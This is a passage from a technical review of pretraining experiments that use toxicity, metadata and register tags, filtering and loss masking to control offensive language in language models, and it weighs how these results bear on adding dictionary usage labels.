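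The training text may explain part of this. Li and colleagues seem to have added the tags to C4, a web collection that its creators had already cleaned. C4 contains little toxic text, so the model would have seen few passages with the toxic tag and had less chance to learn the contrast. Li and colleagues also trained on roughly 20 billion tokens, far fewer than Prabhumoye and colleagues used.

Their own method uses no labels. They added posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, until these made up 10% of the training data. The resulting model was more toxic, but it had also formed a clearer internal distinction between toxic and harmless text. The researchers could then shift its internal signals away from toxicity as it generated text. Even a weak adjustment gave scores of 16 on ToxiGen and 20 on RealToxicityPrompts, both better than with tags, and the error rose only to 2.65.

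If a model can learn the difference between abuse and ordinary speech from enough raw examples, developers may need only a small labelled set afterwards to find that difference inside the model. That possibility is a serious challenge to the dictionary proposal, but dictionary labels could still help with slurs that a whole forum treats as normal vocabulary.

### Sentences, passages and documents

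All these researchers had to decide how much text one tag should cover. Korbak and colleagues found that tagging sentences or lines worked substantially better than tagging whole documents, but they give no figures for the difference. Document tags probably did worse because a "bad" tag also covers a page's harmless sentences. If two sentences in a page of fifty are insulting, a document tag mislabels the other 48, and the model learns less precisely what "bad" means.

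In filtering experiments by Prabhumoye and colleagues, filtering passages of 2,000 tokens reduced toxicity by 16%, while filtering whole documents reduced it by 4.6%. The two tests also differed in other ways. The researchers replaced the discarded passages with clean ones but did not replace the discarded documents, and they removed a larger share of the passages (4.1%) than of the documents (2.5%).

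They also showed that a score depends on how the text is split. One document of about 10,000 characters scored 0.085 as a whole, but when they split it into 5,000-character pieces, the scores averaged 0.243. A tag based on the whole document could therefore be wrong for the part that a model processes at one time.

These results favour smaller units, but none of the experiments tested units smaller than a sentence, whereas a dictionary label would mark a single word.

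### A warning that the model learns to predict

Korbak's tags come before the text they describe, whereas *Safety Pretraining* inserts its tag at random positions inside unsafe text, about 50 times per 1,000 tokens. The model learns to predict the tag like an ordinary word. The tag is therefore mainly useful for its probability, p(tag | text so far), which is high when the text is becoming unsafe.

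A procedure called SafeBeam uses this probability while the model writes. It keeps several partial answers and extends each one with a number of possible next tokens. The model itself serves as the classifier, estimating how likely the warning tag is to come next after each extended version. SafeBeam discards the half most likely to be followed by the tag, keeps the most natural-sounding of the rest, and repeats the process.

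The researchers used this tag together with several changes to the training text. They added them one at a time to find out what each contributed, and measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with. They measured it after teaching the models to follow instructions and then training them on school mathematics problems, because even harmless training like this tends to weaken a model's safety training.

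| Training text and method | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Unaltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with the safest score | 43.8% |
| Safest text plus unsafe text rewritten with explanations | 33.6% |
| The same plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same plus moral education texts | 20.0% |
| The same plus warning tags and SafeBeam | 8.4% |

The total fall from unaltered web text is 30.4 percentage points. The last step, which added the tag and SafeBeam together, accounts for 11.6 of them, or 38%. So 38% is an upper limit on the share due to training with the tag alone, at least for this order of steps. The combined share might be different if the researchers had added the tag and SafeBeam first.

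In another comparison, the attack success rate was about 8% for a model pretrained with the tag and about 30% for a model trained with the tag only in later fine-tuning. This supports Korbak's finding that tags work better when they are introduced earlier. But the first model also seems to have been pretrained on the rewritten texts, refusals and moral education, while the second had standard pretraining. Those changes reduced the rate to 20% without any tag, so they probably explain a large part of the gap.

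The researchers also varied the number of tags. Filling 5% of positions with tags worked better than filling 3% or 10%, so adding more tags does not always help.

The tags in this experiment differ from dictionary labels in what they mark and where they appear. The harm categories include hacking, fraud and physical violence, so polite instructions for making malware would count as very harmful, while an old-fashioned insult in a novel might not. Because the warnings appear at random positions, they don't show which words caused them, whereas a usage label is attached to one word in one sense. The idea of predicting a label before writing the word does carry over. If a model learned to predict when *offensive* was likely to come next, software could reject that continuation in the same way.

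### When to introduce the tags

Five of the same researchers studied the timing more carefully in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026). They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens each, and introduced the full set of changes, including the tag, either at the start or after 20% or 60% of the training. Until then the models saw only safe text. A fourth model saw only safe text throughout.

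The best time to introduce the tags depended on the decoding method. With SafeBeam, models complied with the fewest harmful requests when the tags were present from the start. With ordinary sampling, which ignores the tag, adding them after 20% or 60% of training was usually better. The model that saw only safe text was the least safe of the four straight after pretraining. This agrees with the table above and is evidence against simply removing all harmful text.

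Early tags also gave the model a clearer internal distinction between safe and harmful text. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal signals separated the two best when the model had seen warning tags from the beginning. Without tags, starting early made only a slight difference. This is some of the better evidence that labels can change what a model learns as well as how it writes.

SafeBeam, however, worked better with a later start against computer-generated strings of text designed to break a model's safety training. Starting SafeBeam early also made the model refuse slightly more harmless requests, although the answers it did give were more often helpful. With a later start, the model also saw fewer rewritten texts and refusals, so timing and quantity changed together. Sam and colleagues point out that more of this material did not consistently produce safer models, which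 suggests that timing has an effect of its own.

For dictionary labels, this suggests first deciding whether the finished model will use the labels when it writes. If it will, the labels should probably be in the text from the start. If the labels are only meant to improve ordinary, untagged output, the evidence for including them from the start is weaker. Korbak's result does not settle this, because that model also had a tag in its prompt.

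### One dimension and a classifier's verdict

Every tag in these experiments is a version of "acceptable" or "unacceptable", which is much less than a dictionary records. Archaic words like *fain* and slang like *breadbasket* would presumably count as good under any of these schemes, so asking for good text would not keep them out of a business letter. The schemes can also only tag a word like *coolie*, which is both old and offensive, as bad.

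Many labels create problems that two tags do not. Each of Oxford's twenty-two labels can be present or absent, which allows more than four million combinations. Most would never occur, but many of those that do would be rare in the training data. *MOSAIC* (2026) names this growth in combinations as a main difficulty, along with interference between tags and refusals of harmless requests. It uses a separate set of tags for each safety category and trains them on a finished model whose other parameters stay fixed, so it does not show how these problems would affect pretraining. The 844 features used by Castillo and colleagues suggest that a model can train with far more than two tags, though no editor chose those features.

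Labels may work less well when they are rare. In one variation, Prabhumoye and colleagues put the worded non-toxic tag on about 4% of all passages instead of 31%. For the 357-million-parameter models, the reduction in toxicity dropped from about 60% to between 27% and 37%. For the 1.3-billion-parameter models, the reductions were still 51% and 60%, so larger models may need fewer examples. But the label *nautical slang* would appear in far less than 4% of passages, and nobody has tested tags that rare in this setting.

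The tags also come from a different source, since they rely on scores from models. While choosing a scorer for *Safety Pretraining*, the researchers tried Llama 3.1 8B on an article about a student's automatic sunglasses. The article jokingly described the sun as a glowing ball that sends out radiation. The model gave the article 4 out of 5 for harm, citing "suggestion of self-harm and potential radiation exposure". The researchers chose other models for the final scores, but they used the higher of two scores for each text, accepting more false alarms to miss less of the harmful material.

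A lexicographer would not make that mistake, though labels on dictionary senses have their own problems with quoted insults. The experiments show that a model can learn a useful distinction from a noisy classifier's labels when the distinction is broad and examples are plentiful. No one has trained two otherwise identical models to compare an editor's labels with a classifier's, so we don't know which would work better.

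Such a comparison would also need a different test. Detoxify and Perspective API give one score for rudeness, so neither would detect that a model had stopped using *fain* or started using *Negro* as a neutral term. Researchers would have to count how often each model used labelled words in their labelled senses unprompted, and have people check a sample of the results.

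## Pretraining experiments with source, topic and register metadata

Tags can also describe a text without judging it. Developers know the web address of almost every page they collect, and a classifier can add the page's topic or its text register (the kind of document it is). Most dictionary labels, such as *nautical slang* and *literary*, are similarly neutral, so they resemble these tags more than a toxicity score. Researchers call training on such tags metadata conditioning. Several groups tested it in 2025, mostly to find out whether it makes models learn faster.

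### A web address before each document

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) introduced the best-known method, MeCo, in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. In their example, pages about the Apple executive Tim Cook range from biographies to jokes like "Tim doesn't cook anymore", and ordinary training treats them all alike. MeCo puts the website's domain name above each document, which gives the model a clue about the kind of page before the text begins.

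During the first 90% of training, the model reads each document tagged with its domain name, but the training loss excludes its predictions of the name (loss masking). Gao and colleagues chose this because training on the names slightly lowered test scores. The last 10% is a cooldown on untagged documents, which are essential to the method. A model trained only on tagged documents averaged 50.3 on ten tests of knowledge and reasoning when the questions had no tag, compared with 55.7 for ordinary training and 56.7 for MeCo. Spreading the untagged documents evenly through training worked almost as well (56.4).

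These scores are for models with 1.6 billion parameters trained on 160 billion tokens of text. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7, so MeCo reached the same score with a third less data. Models improve slowly at this stage, so even a one-point gain corresponds to a large saving in data. The gain was 0.2 points for a model with 600 million parameters and 0.6 points for models with 3 billion and 8 billion. Each figure comes from a single run. When the researchers repeated the last tenth of the ordinary run with different data, the average score varied by only about 0.1 points, but this check did not cover the first nine-tenths.

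The domain name can also be used to steer what the model writes. Gao and colleagues had their models write 4,096 short texts and scored them with Detoxify, as Korbak and colleagues had done. When prompted with English Wikipedia's domain name, MeCo's model was several times less likely to produce toxic text than an ordinary model with no prompt. Some of the difference probably comes from a change of subject, since an encyclopaedia article offers fewer occasions for abuse than a forum thread. The domain name selects a kind of document but does not rule out any particular word, since Wikipedia has articles about slurs that quote them.

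The choice of site also affected accuracy. On a set of common-sense questions, MeCo's model scored 60.9 when the prompt began with the name of a trivia website and 53.6 when it began with 4chan's. Tags for crude language could have a similar side effect. If text labeled *vulgar slang* also contains more mistakes than average, a model writing under that label may produce text that is less accurate as well as cruder.

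### Fine and coarse descriptions

Gao and colleagues also tested why domain names help. When they replaced each name with a random string of characters, the average score was still 56.7. The model apparently benefits from knowing which documents belong together, whatever the group is called. If dictionary labels work the same way, a model would learn about as well from a tag reading *X7* as from one reading *offensive*, as long as the same texts had it. Topics of a few words, such as "technology leader biography", worked about as well as domain names (56.6). Using only the ending of the domain name, such as "org", roughly halved the gain.

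Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, compared three kinds of tag and found that only the full web address sped up learning. The other two were a score for educational quality and a combination of topic and format, such as "Health" and "Knowledge Article". The researchers trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and left a tenth of the documents untagged throughout. A model trained with addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion.

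On nine tests, the model trained with web addresses scored 47.8, against 46.7 for ordinary training. Quality scores gave 46.6, and topic and format tags gave 46.7. Adding the quality score to the address removed the gain (46.1). Fan and colleagues also tried MeCo but could not reproduce its advantage, and their version scored 46.7, the same as ordinary training. They suggest that differences in data, models or testing software may explain this. Web addresses therefore helped in both teams' experiments, but the 33% saving is less certain.

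Topics and quality scores may have failed because they were too coarse. The quality score had only three values in this collection, and the 24 topics and 24 formats allowed 576 combinations, while the web has millions of addresses. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, therefore repeated the experiment with two-digit quality scores and with free-form descriptions of topic and format written by a language model. They also tried putting each tag after the text. The table gives the average score on the same nine tests, where ordinary training scored 46.7.

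| Tag | Before the text | After the text |
|---|---|---|
| Full web address | 47.7 | 46.8 |
| Quality score, three values | 46.6 | 47.1 |
| Quality score, two digits | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| Topic and format, 576 combinations | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, free wording | 47.3 | 47.3 |

Detailed tags helped when placed before the text, but coarse tags did not. Models trained with addresses or two-digit scores needed 60 billion tokens to match ordinary training on 100 billion, and models trained with freely worded topics needed 80 billion.

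The three-value quality score did help when it was placed after the text. A tag there can't affect how the model reads the text, so the researchers trained the model to predict it as an additional task. They suspect that the model learned to predict the two-digit score at the expense of other learning, because it became very good at predicting scores and worse at representing topics. A coarse dictionary label might therefore be useful at the end of a passage, where the model would have to work out whether the text was formal, dated or offensive. The label would come too late to steer the passage itself, but software could still use the probability the model assigns to it to reject drafts, as SafeBeam does.

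The differences in the table are small. The researchers averaged three runs for each kind of tag that beat ordinary training, but apparently not for the others. They also tried five new tokens that were the same for nearly every document and so gave no information about it. These alone raised the score to 47.1. The model seems to have used them to track document quality, since it attended less to one of them in high-quality documents. Still, if uninformative tokens can add 0.4 points, a gain of 0.6 from a detailed tag is only modest evidence that the tag's content helped.

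### Short prompts

In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, the model trained with web addresses had an advantage only when each test question followed five worked examples. Without the examples, it scored 46.9 and the ordinary model 46.7. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) had already found a more serious problem with short prompts in experiments with artificial languages.

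They generated their training text with context-free grammars, which are sets of rules for replacing symbols with other symbols. Each string started as one symbol, and in each of five rounds they replaced every symbol with two or three others, which gave a string of 32 to 243 symbols. For each round they chose at random between two sets of rules, so there were 2⁵ = 32 possible grammars. A tag could identify the rules chosen for the first round, the first three rounds or all five. Half of the training strings had the tag, and the rest had blanks in its place.

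The researchers then gave each model the beginning of a string, without a tag, and checked whether the string it produced followed the rules. The table shows the share of correct strings.

| Rounds revealed by the tag in training | 5-symbol prompt | 10 symbols | 25 symbols | 50 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| First round | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| First three | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
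| All five | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

With a five-symbol prompt, the ordinary model was right 81% of the time, while the model trained with complete tags was never right. With longer prompts, the models trained with tags did as well as the ordinary model, and some did slightly better.

Higuchi and colleagues explain this with the same kind of weighted average that describes a model guessing between Wikipedia and Reddit:

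p(continuation | prompt) = Σ p(continuation | prompt, tag) × p(tag | prompt)

The sum is over the possible tags. A model that trains with tags gets good practice at the first factor, continuing a string when the grammar is known. It gets less practice at the second, working out the grammar from the string, because the tag often gives the grammar away. Only a long prompt contains enough evidence to make up for this. Tests of the models' internal signals support this explanation. In models trained with three or five rounds of tags, simple classifiers applied to those signals after five symbols identified the grammar no better than chance.

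The models were almost equally good at predicting the next symbol, even near the start of a string, which is hard to reconcile with a fall from 81% to zero. A single wrong symbol makes the whole string count as wrong, but that may not fully explain the fall.

Real language is also much more redundant than these strings, and no usage label determines a text as completely as the five-round tag did. The tag that revealed only the first round is the closest match to a plain *formal* or *informal* tag. It barely reduced performance on short prompts and may have improved it on longer ones, although the results for five-symbol prompts varied a lot between runs.

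A chatbot trained with tags may become worse at picking up the tone of a brief message. A message like "gonna be late lol" gives the model very few words from which to infer that the conversation is informal. Developers can remedy this by supplying the tag, since all the tagged models in this experiment predicted text much better when they had one. A developer who wants neutral writing by default would have to supply one anyway.

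### Steering by topic and format

Topic and format tags did nothing for learning speed, but they did give control. When Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi put a fitting topic and format in front of the test questions, the average score of the model trained on those tags rose from 46.7 to 47.5. They also tried exaggerating the tag's influence, with a method from image generation:

guided p ∝ p(untagged) × (p(tagged) ÷ p(untagged))^g

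Here g is the strength. At 0 the tag has no effect, at 1 it has its normal effect, and above 1 the effect is exaggerated. The symbol ∝ means that software then rescales the results to add up to 100%. In the invented *breadbasket* example, the word had a probability of about 0.6% without a tag and 0.1% with a neutral one. At a strength of 2, it would fall to 0.6% × (0.1 ÷ 0.6)², or about 0.02% before rescaling. A developer can therefore choose how strictly to keep labelled words out of default output without retraining the model.

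The researchers asked GPT-4o to rate continuations of 50 health prompts and 50 history prompts from 1 to 10 for qualities such as coherence and correctness. For the model trained on topic and format tags, exaggerating the tags' effect to a strength of 1.5 raised the average from 8.0 to 9.1 for health and from 5.4 to 7.2 for history. Tags at normal strength made little difference. An ordinary model given the same tags at a strength of 1.5 scored 7.7 and 6.0, so training on the tags mattered. However, the ordinary model did better in one comparison, which was of quality scores on history prompts.

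Setting a tag's strength too high distorts what the model writes about. When the model completed a sentence on why Julius Caesar was assassinated without using the tag, it mentioned his wish to become king. With the tags "Fashion & Beauty" and "Personal Blog" at a strength of 2, it gave "his taste in makeup" as the reason. A neutral tag at high strength might similarly pull a story about a boxing match, for instance, towards the subjects that neutral text usually covers.

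The evidence that these tags control register consists of examples, since GPT-4o was not rating tone. When completing "Paris is known for", the model wrote a plain list of facts under the New York Times's address and something chattier under Reddit's. This looks like control of register, but only a systematic test would show how reliable it is. The formula also allows negative strengths, which push the writing away from a tag. A developer might use a negative strength with *offensive*, though none of these experiments tried this with a warning label.

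### Models trained on a single register

Developers can also use registers to choose which texts to train a model on. Myntti and colleagues trained models with 1.71 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens each, mostly from one register at a time, and tested them on nine standard benchmarks without worked examples. The table shows some of their average scores.

| Training text | Average accuracy |
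|---|---|
| Best mixture (instructions, information and opinion) | 47.5% |
| Pages that both inform and instruct | 46.5% |
| Unfiltered mixture of all registers | 45.7% |
| How-to instructions | 44.7% |
| Opinion | 44.7% |
| Discussion forums | 43.1% |
| News | 41.8% |
| Advertising and commercial sites | 39.3% |
| Song lyrics and poems | 35.8% |

The weak result for news and the strong result for opinion surprised the researchers. The averages hide large differences between tests. The model trained on how-to instructions beat almost all the others on questions about handling physical objects, but was among the worst on general knowledge. Narrative text, such as blogs and news, helped with questions about social situations but hardly at all with the harder science questions.

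None of these models was trained with tags, so the experiment shows that the register of the training text matters, but not that a model would benefit from a tag naming it. The results also favor tagging over filtering. When the researchers added discussion forums to one of their best mixtures, the average fell from 47.2% to 46.4%, so a developer who cared only about these tests would leave forums out. But forums contain a lot of informal language, and none of the nine tests measures whether a model understands slang. Myntti and colleagues make a similar point about lyrics, which did not help on any of the tests. With tags, a developer could keep the forums and still prompt the model for another kind of writing.

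The accuracy of a register tag depends on the classifier that assigns it. The labels came with the training text, a web collection that Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues (2025) describe in *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)*. Myntti and colleagues report that such classifiers have come close to human performance and can identify registers even in languages missing from the classifiers' training data.

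But people do not agree perfectly on registers themselves. In *Beyond the English Web*, Repo, Skantsi and colleagues (2021) had annotators sort French and Swedish web pages by a very similar scheme. Before the annotators discussed their differences, their labels agreed with an F1 score of 78% for French and 84% for Swedish. These figures are not corrected for chance, so they can't be compared directly with the agreement on slurs, but register looks easier to judge. The scheme gives several labels to pages that mix registers. In the experiment by Myntti and colleagues, misclassified pages would have made the registers' training sets more alike, so the true differences between registers may be larger than those in the table.

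### Tags in a large model

Most of these models are tiny by current standards. StepFun's *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a much larger model that was also trained with descriptive tags. It has 196 billion parameters, 11 billion of them active for each token, and was pretrained on about 17.6 trillion tokens, roughly a hundred times as many as in MeCo's main experiment. Each training example began with a readable tag giving its content type (such as code, book, paper or web page), language, domain and source.

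Gao and colleagues excluded the tags from the training loss from the start. StepFun included them for about the first 3.8 trillion tokens, so the model learned to predict the tags as well as the text. After that, StepFun kept the tags in the input but excluded them from the loss. StepFun hypothesized that the model had by then learned to use the tags, and that training could focus entirely on predicting the text.

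The description of the tags includes no comparison with an untagged model, so we can't tell from it how much the tags helped. It does show that a capable model can be trained with descriptive tags at this scale. The content types are coarser than text registers. The type "web", for example, covers both a government notice and a forum argument, so any information about tone would have to come from the domain or the source.

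### Expectations for dictionary labels

On this evidence, a few dictionary labels placed in front of whole documents would probably not make a model learn faster. Oxford has twenty-two labels, far fewer than the 576 combinations of topic and format that gave no gain. The labels could still steer what the model writes, as topics and formats did. Since the aim of the proposal is control, the lack of a speed-up is not a serious objection, but it means that faster training won't make up for the computing time spent on labelling. When Gao and colleagues had a language model write a topic for each document, it took about as much computing time as training the 1.6-billion-parameter model. Deciding which sense of each labelled word a writer meant could easily take more.

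Speeding up learning and controlling output may also require different amounts of detail in the tags. Two-digit quality scores sped up learning, while three-value scores in the same position did not. But Prabhumoye and colleagues reduced toxicity much more with two broad values than with exact scores. One possible compromise is to use a broad tag for control and add a detailed profile of each document, such as how many of its words are informal, dated or offensive. However, extra tags can cancel each other out. Adding a quality score to web addresses made models worse in one experiment, and combining addresses with two-digit scores brought no lasting benefit in another.

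The cooldown teaches the model to work without tags by training it on ordinary documents, but these include slang and insults. A developer who wants untagged output to be neutral might use only neutral text for the cooldown, so that the model learns to treat a missing tag as a neutral one. This is a guess, because none of these experiments tried it.

Labels on individual words remain untested, since every tag in these experiments covered a whole document or a long stretch of one. The results are also limited because Fan's two teams trained only on pages with a good score for educational value, which presumably contain few of the words that carry warning labels in dictionaries.

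The HPLT collection would allow a fairly direct test, since its documents already have register labels. Researchers could train one model with those labels as tags and another with the same tags plus dictionary labels on individual words. Comparing the two models would show whether a word's label adds information beyond the document's register. If Rundell's view of labels like *informal* is right, *offensive* is more likely than *informal* to make a difference.

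## Experiments on understanding offensive language without producing it

A person can look up *imbecile*, learn what it means and never say it. The dictionary proposal assumes that a language model can do the same. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) found that removing insults from the training text, the obvious way to stop a model from writing them, also makes the model worse at recognising them.

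They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on C4 without its usual word filter. They scored each document with Perspective API and removed those above a chosen threshold. To test recognition, they fine-tuned every model on labelled examples of offensive text and had it classify new examples. The table shows the changes relative to a model trained on all the text.

| Documents removed | Text kept | Toxic output | Recognition of toxic text |
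|---|---|---|---|
| The least toxic | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% |
| Toxicity above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0% | −0.9% |
| Toxicity above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% |
| Toxicity above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% |
| Toxicity above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% |
| Any with a word from a list of obscene words | 79% | −25.6% | −1.8% |

Moderate filtering looks worthwhile, since it cuts toxic output by a third and recognition by less than 2%. The strictest filter reduces recognition more, mostly on DynaHate, a deliberately difficult collection of hate speech. Accuracy on one round of DynaHate fell from 84.2% to 75.6%, while accuracy on ToxiGen fell only from 91.1% to 90.2%. The strictest filter also discarded 39% of the training text, so some of the loss may come from having less training data. Every model had extra training on the recognition task, so the figures may understate how much less the filtered models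 learned in pretraining.

Of these filters, the word list is the most like a dictionary. It reduced recognition as much as the 0.5 threshold did, but reduced toxic output less. A developer who removed every page containing a word labelled *offensive* would probably face a similarly poor trade-off, and would also lose the pages that explain why the word hurts people.

Offensive language also appears in good writing. Books were the most toxic part of the Pile, and a separate classifier rated them as high-quality text. Removing the books from the training data reduced the model's toxic output by 6.2% and its recognition of toxic language by 1.3%.

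Developers still filter pretraining text. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a 501-billion-parameter open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. The company used automated filters to remove "not safe for work" material from the pretraining text and later trained the model to refuse harmful requests. Its account of the filtering gives no figures for how much understanding the model lost.

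### Adding toxic text on purpose

Li and colleagues found that models trained on 4chan posts were easier to steer away from abuse. They added the posts to a constant amount of clean text, rather than filtering them out, so that the posts made up 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the total. They trained a one-billion-parameter model, OLMo-1B, twice on each mixture.

Their reasoning starts from how models store concepts. A model represents a concept roughly as a direction in the space of its internal signals, but it has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap. Li and colleagues measure the overlap of concept *i* with the others by comparing its direction vᵢ, a vector of length 1, with each of theirs:

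entanglement of i = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| for any other concept j

An overlap of 0 means that a feature's direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means that it lies along the same line as another one. In a toy model with 12 features and only four dimensions, a rare feature overlapped heavily with the others. As the researchers added more examples of it, its overlap fell towards the average for the rest, about 0.8. If toxicity works the same way, a model that has seen little abuse will have a direction for it that overlaps heavily with other features, and pushing the model away from that direction will disturb unrelated abilities.

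The evidence from the larger models is consistent with this, though the average difference is small. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the signals from each attention head, a component that gathers information from earlier tokens, to tell toxic from harmless text in ToxiGen. The classifiers were more accurate on average in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the clean model, by 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points (95% confidence interval). More heads also reached high accuracy in the model with 4chan text, which matters because the researchers steered a model by adjusting only 30 heads. Of the 50 vocabulary tokens closest to each model's toxicity direction, about six were toxic words in the clean model and 11 in the model with 4chan text.

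The next table pairs clean models with 10% models that predicted ordinary web text with similar error. Toxicity scores run from 0 to 100.

| Training text and steering | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, no steering | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% 4chan, no steering | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Clean, medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| 10% 4chan, weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
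| Clean, strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan, medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |

On ToxiGen, the model trained on 4chan text was much easier to correct. On RealToxicityPrompts, its advantage was slight for the middle pair and absent for the last pair. When 4chan text made up more than 10% of the training data, the steered models became more toxic again.

The benefit also depends on the method of correction. After Li and colleagues used preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, the 10% model scored 13.0 on RealToxicityPrompts and the clean model scored 29.7. After ordinary fine-tuning on good examples, the scores were much closer, at 25.8 and 28.0.

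With any of these methods, the model first learns to write abuse, and someone has to correct it afterwards.

### Reading a word without training to write it

Loss masking tries to avoid the problem at the source. The model still reads the offensive words, but training never rewards it for predicting them. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, under the name SLUNG (Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate). An invented sentence shows the principle:

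> The captain called him a limey, and he walked out in disgust.

Ordinary training adjusts the model to predict *limey* from the words before it, and to predict "walked out in disgust" from the text before that phrase, including *limey*. SLUNG drops the first adjustment and keeps the second. To predict the man's reaction well, the model has to form some representation of *limey* as an insult.

The loss is the quantity that training reduces. SLUNG gives every token a mark of high or low risk and treats the two kinds differently:

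loss = − Σ log p(xᵢ | earlier tokens) − Σ f(xᵢ | earlier tokens)

The first sum covers the low-risk tokens and is the ordinary loss. The second covers the high-risk tokens, and f takes one of two forms:

- **Masked:** f = 0, so training neither encourages nor discourages the token.
- **Unlikelihood:** f = log(1 − p(xᵢ | earlier tokens)), so training pushes the token's probability down.

Suppose the model gives *limey* a probability of 5%. Under ordinary training, the word adds about 3.0 to the loss, and raising its probability lowers the loss. Under masking, the word adds nothing. Under the unlikelihood form, it adds only 0.05, but it would add 2.3 if its probability were 90%, so the penalty is largest when the model is most likely to write the word.

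Wang and colleagues couldn't afford to pretrain a model from scratch, so they took OLMo-1B near the end of its training and reran the last 1,020 steps, about four billion tokens. Little of the model's earlier training text was abusive, because its corpus, Dolma, had been through a toxicity filter. For the rerun, the researchers replaced about 5% of the text with Reddit documents that had failed this filter, a total of 212 million tokens.

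Most of this material was not itself toxic. A classifier scored each sentence for toxicity. Sentences scoring above 0.99 contained only 34 million tokens, those below 0.0001 contained 97 million, and the 81 million tokens in between were doubtful. The researchers compared five ways of using them.

| Version | Harmless sentences | Doubtful sentences | Toxic sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control (original OLMo) | absent | absent | absent |
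| Low-risk baseline | ordinary loss | absent | absent |
| Toxic baseline | ordinary loss | ordinary loss | ordinary loss |
| Masked SLUNG | ordinary loss | masked | masked |
| Unlikelihood SLUNG | ordinary loss | ordinary loss | penalised |

In this experiment, the marks covered whole sentences. If the sentence about the captain scored as toxic, SLUNG would mask all of it, and the model could learn about the insult only from the text that followed.

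To measure production, the researchers had each model continue 2,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, always choosing the most probable next token, and scored the continuations with Perspective API. To measure understanding, they trained a simple classifier on each model's internal signals to separate toxic from harmless comments. They calculated how often the classifier ranked a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, which would happen 50% of the time by guessing.

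The toxic baseline produced by far the most toxic text. The control produced the least, but was also the worst at telling toxic comments from harmless ones. Both forms of SLUNG were better than even the toxic baseline at telling them apart, while producing much less toxic text. Training on harmless Reddit sentences did not improve the low-risk baseline, so the gain came from the toxic sentences rather than familiarity with Reddit. The advantage remained after instruction tuning.

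These results are good evidence that a model can learn to recognise abuse from text it is never trained to write. But in a shorter series of runs with up to 320 million Reddit tokens out of a billion, masked SLUNG's output became more toxic as the share of Reddit text grew, though much more slowly than with ordinary training.

The unlikelihood form had a higher perplexity on harmless Reddit text than masking did, at 17.9 compared with 17.1. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. The researchers suspect that penalising toxic posts also pushed the model away from Reddit's ordinary style. This would be a serious fault for a dictionary label, which is meant to discourage one word and not the casual writing around it.

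The marks could also come from something other than a toxicity classifier. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) estimates how much each training token contributes to toxic behaviour and suppresses the worst ones during training, which cut toxicity by up to a factor of ten. That figure measures the toxicity of the model's output, not whether the model still understood the suppressed words.

### Authors without names

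Wang and colleagues also ran a test closer to the level of single words. They used TOFU, a collection of questions and answers about invented authors, so the facts could not have been in the model's earlier training data. They fine-tuned OLMo-1B on the answers alone and marked only the authors' names as high-risk. Then they asked it the questions and had GPT-4o judge the replies.

| Training | Replies containing an author's name | Fully correct | At least partly correct |
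|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 3.5% | 15.5% |
| Ordinary | 34.3% | 28.2% | 51.4% |
| Masked SLUNG | 4.1% | 20.8% | 44.0% |
| Unlikelihood SLUNG | 1.5% | 22.3% | 43.6% |

Masking reduced the use of names by 88% and fully correct answers by about a quarter. The untrained model used names so often because it copied them from the questions. The masked model was given the same names but avoided repeating them. When asked what Roshni Rahman is best known for, it began "She is best known for writing books in the genre of Chick Lit."

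This experiment is the clearest demonstration that a model can connect facts to a word it hardly ever writes, but it was small. Each method had three short training runs, and the researchers checked the judge's verdicts against their own on 15 replies. An author's name is also easier to avoid than most words, because a pronoun can usually replace it.

Word order probably also matters. In a sentence such as "Roshni Rahman is best known for her work in Chick Lit", the facts follow the name, so the model can use the name to predict them. If the name came last, no later word in the answer would depend on it, so with masking the model would learn nothing about it.

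A dictionary entry gives the headword first, then the label, then the definition, so a developer could mask the loss on the headword and train the model to predict "dated, now offensive" and the meaning after it. None of these experiments tried this, but it would let the model learn about the word from its label without being trained to write the word.

### Masking a whole subject

Masking can also destroy understanding if it covers too much. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove medical knowledge from their models as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They either masked the loss on medical tokens or replaced those tokens with a placeholder. When they replaced the tokens, an unfiltered model could match their largest filtered model at predicting medical text with about 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about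 1/30 when they filtered whole documents. The models trained with token filtering scored near chance on two medical exams.

Rathi and Radford marked whole phrases, such as "insert the catheter", which left little text from which a model could learn medicine. In the experiment with invented authors, Wang and colleagues marked only the names and left the facts unmarked. A developer who wants a model to understand a slur would therefore have to keep the surrounding discussion in the loss.

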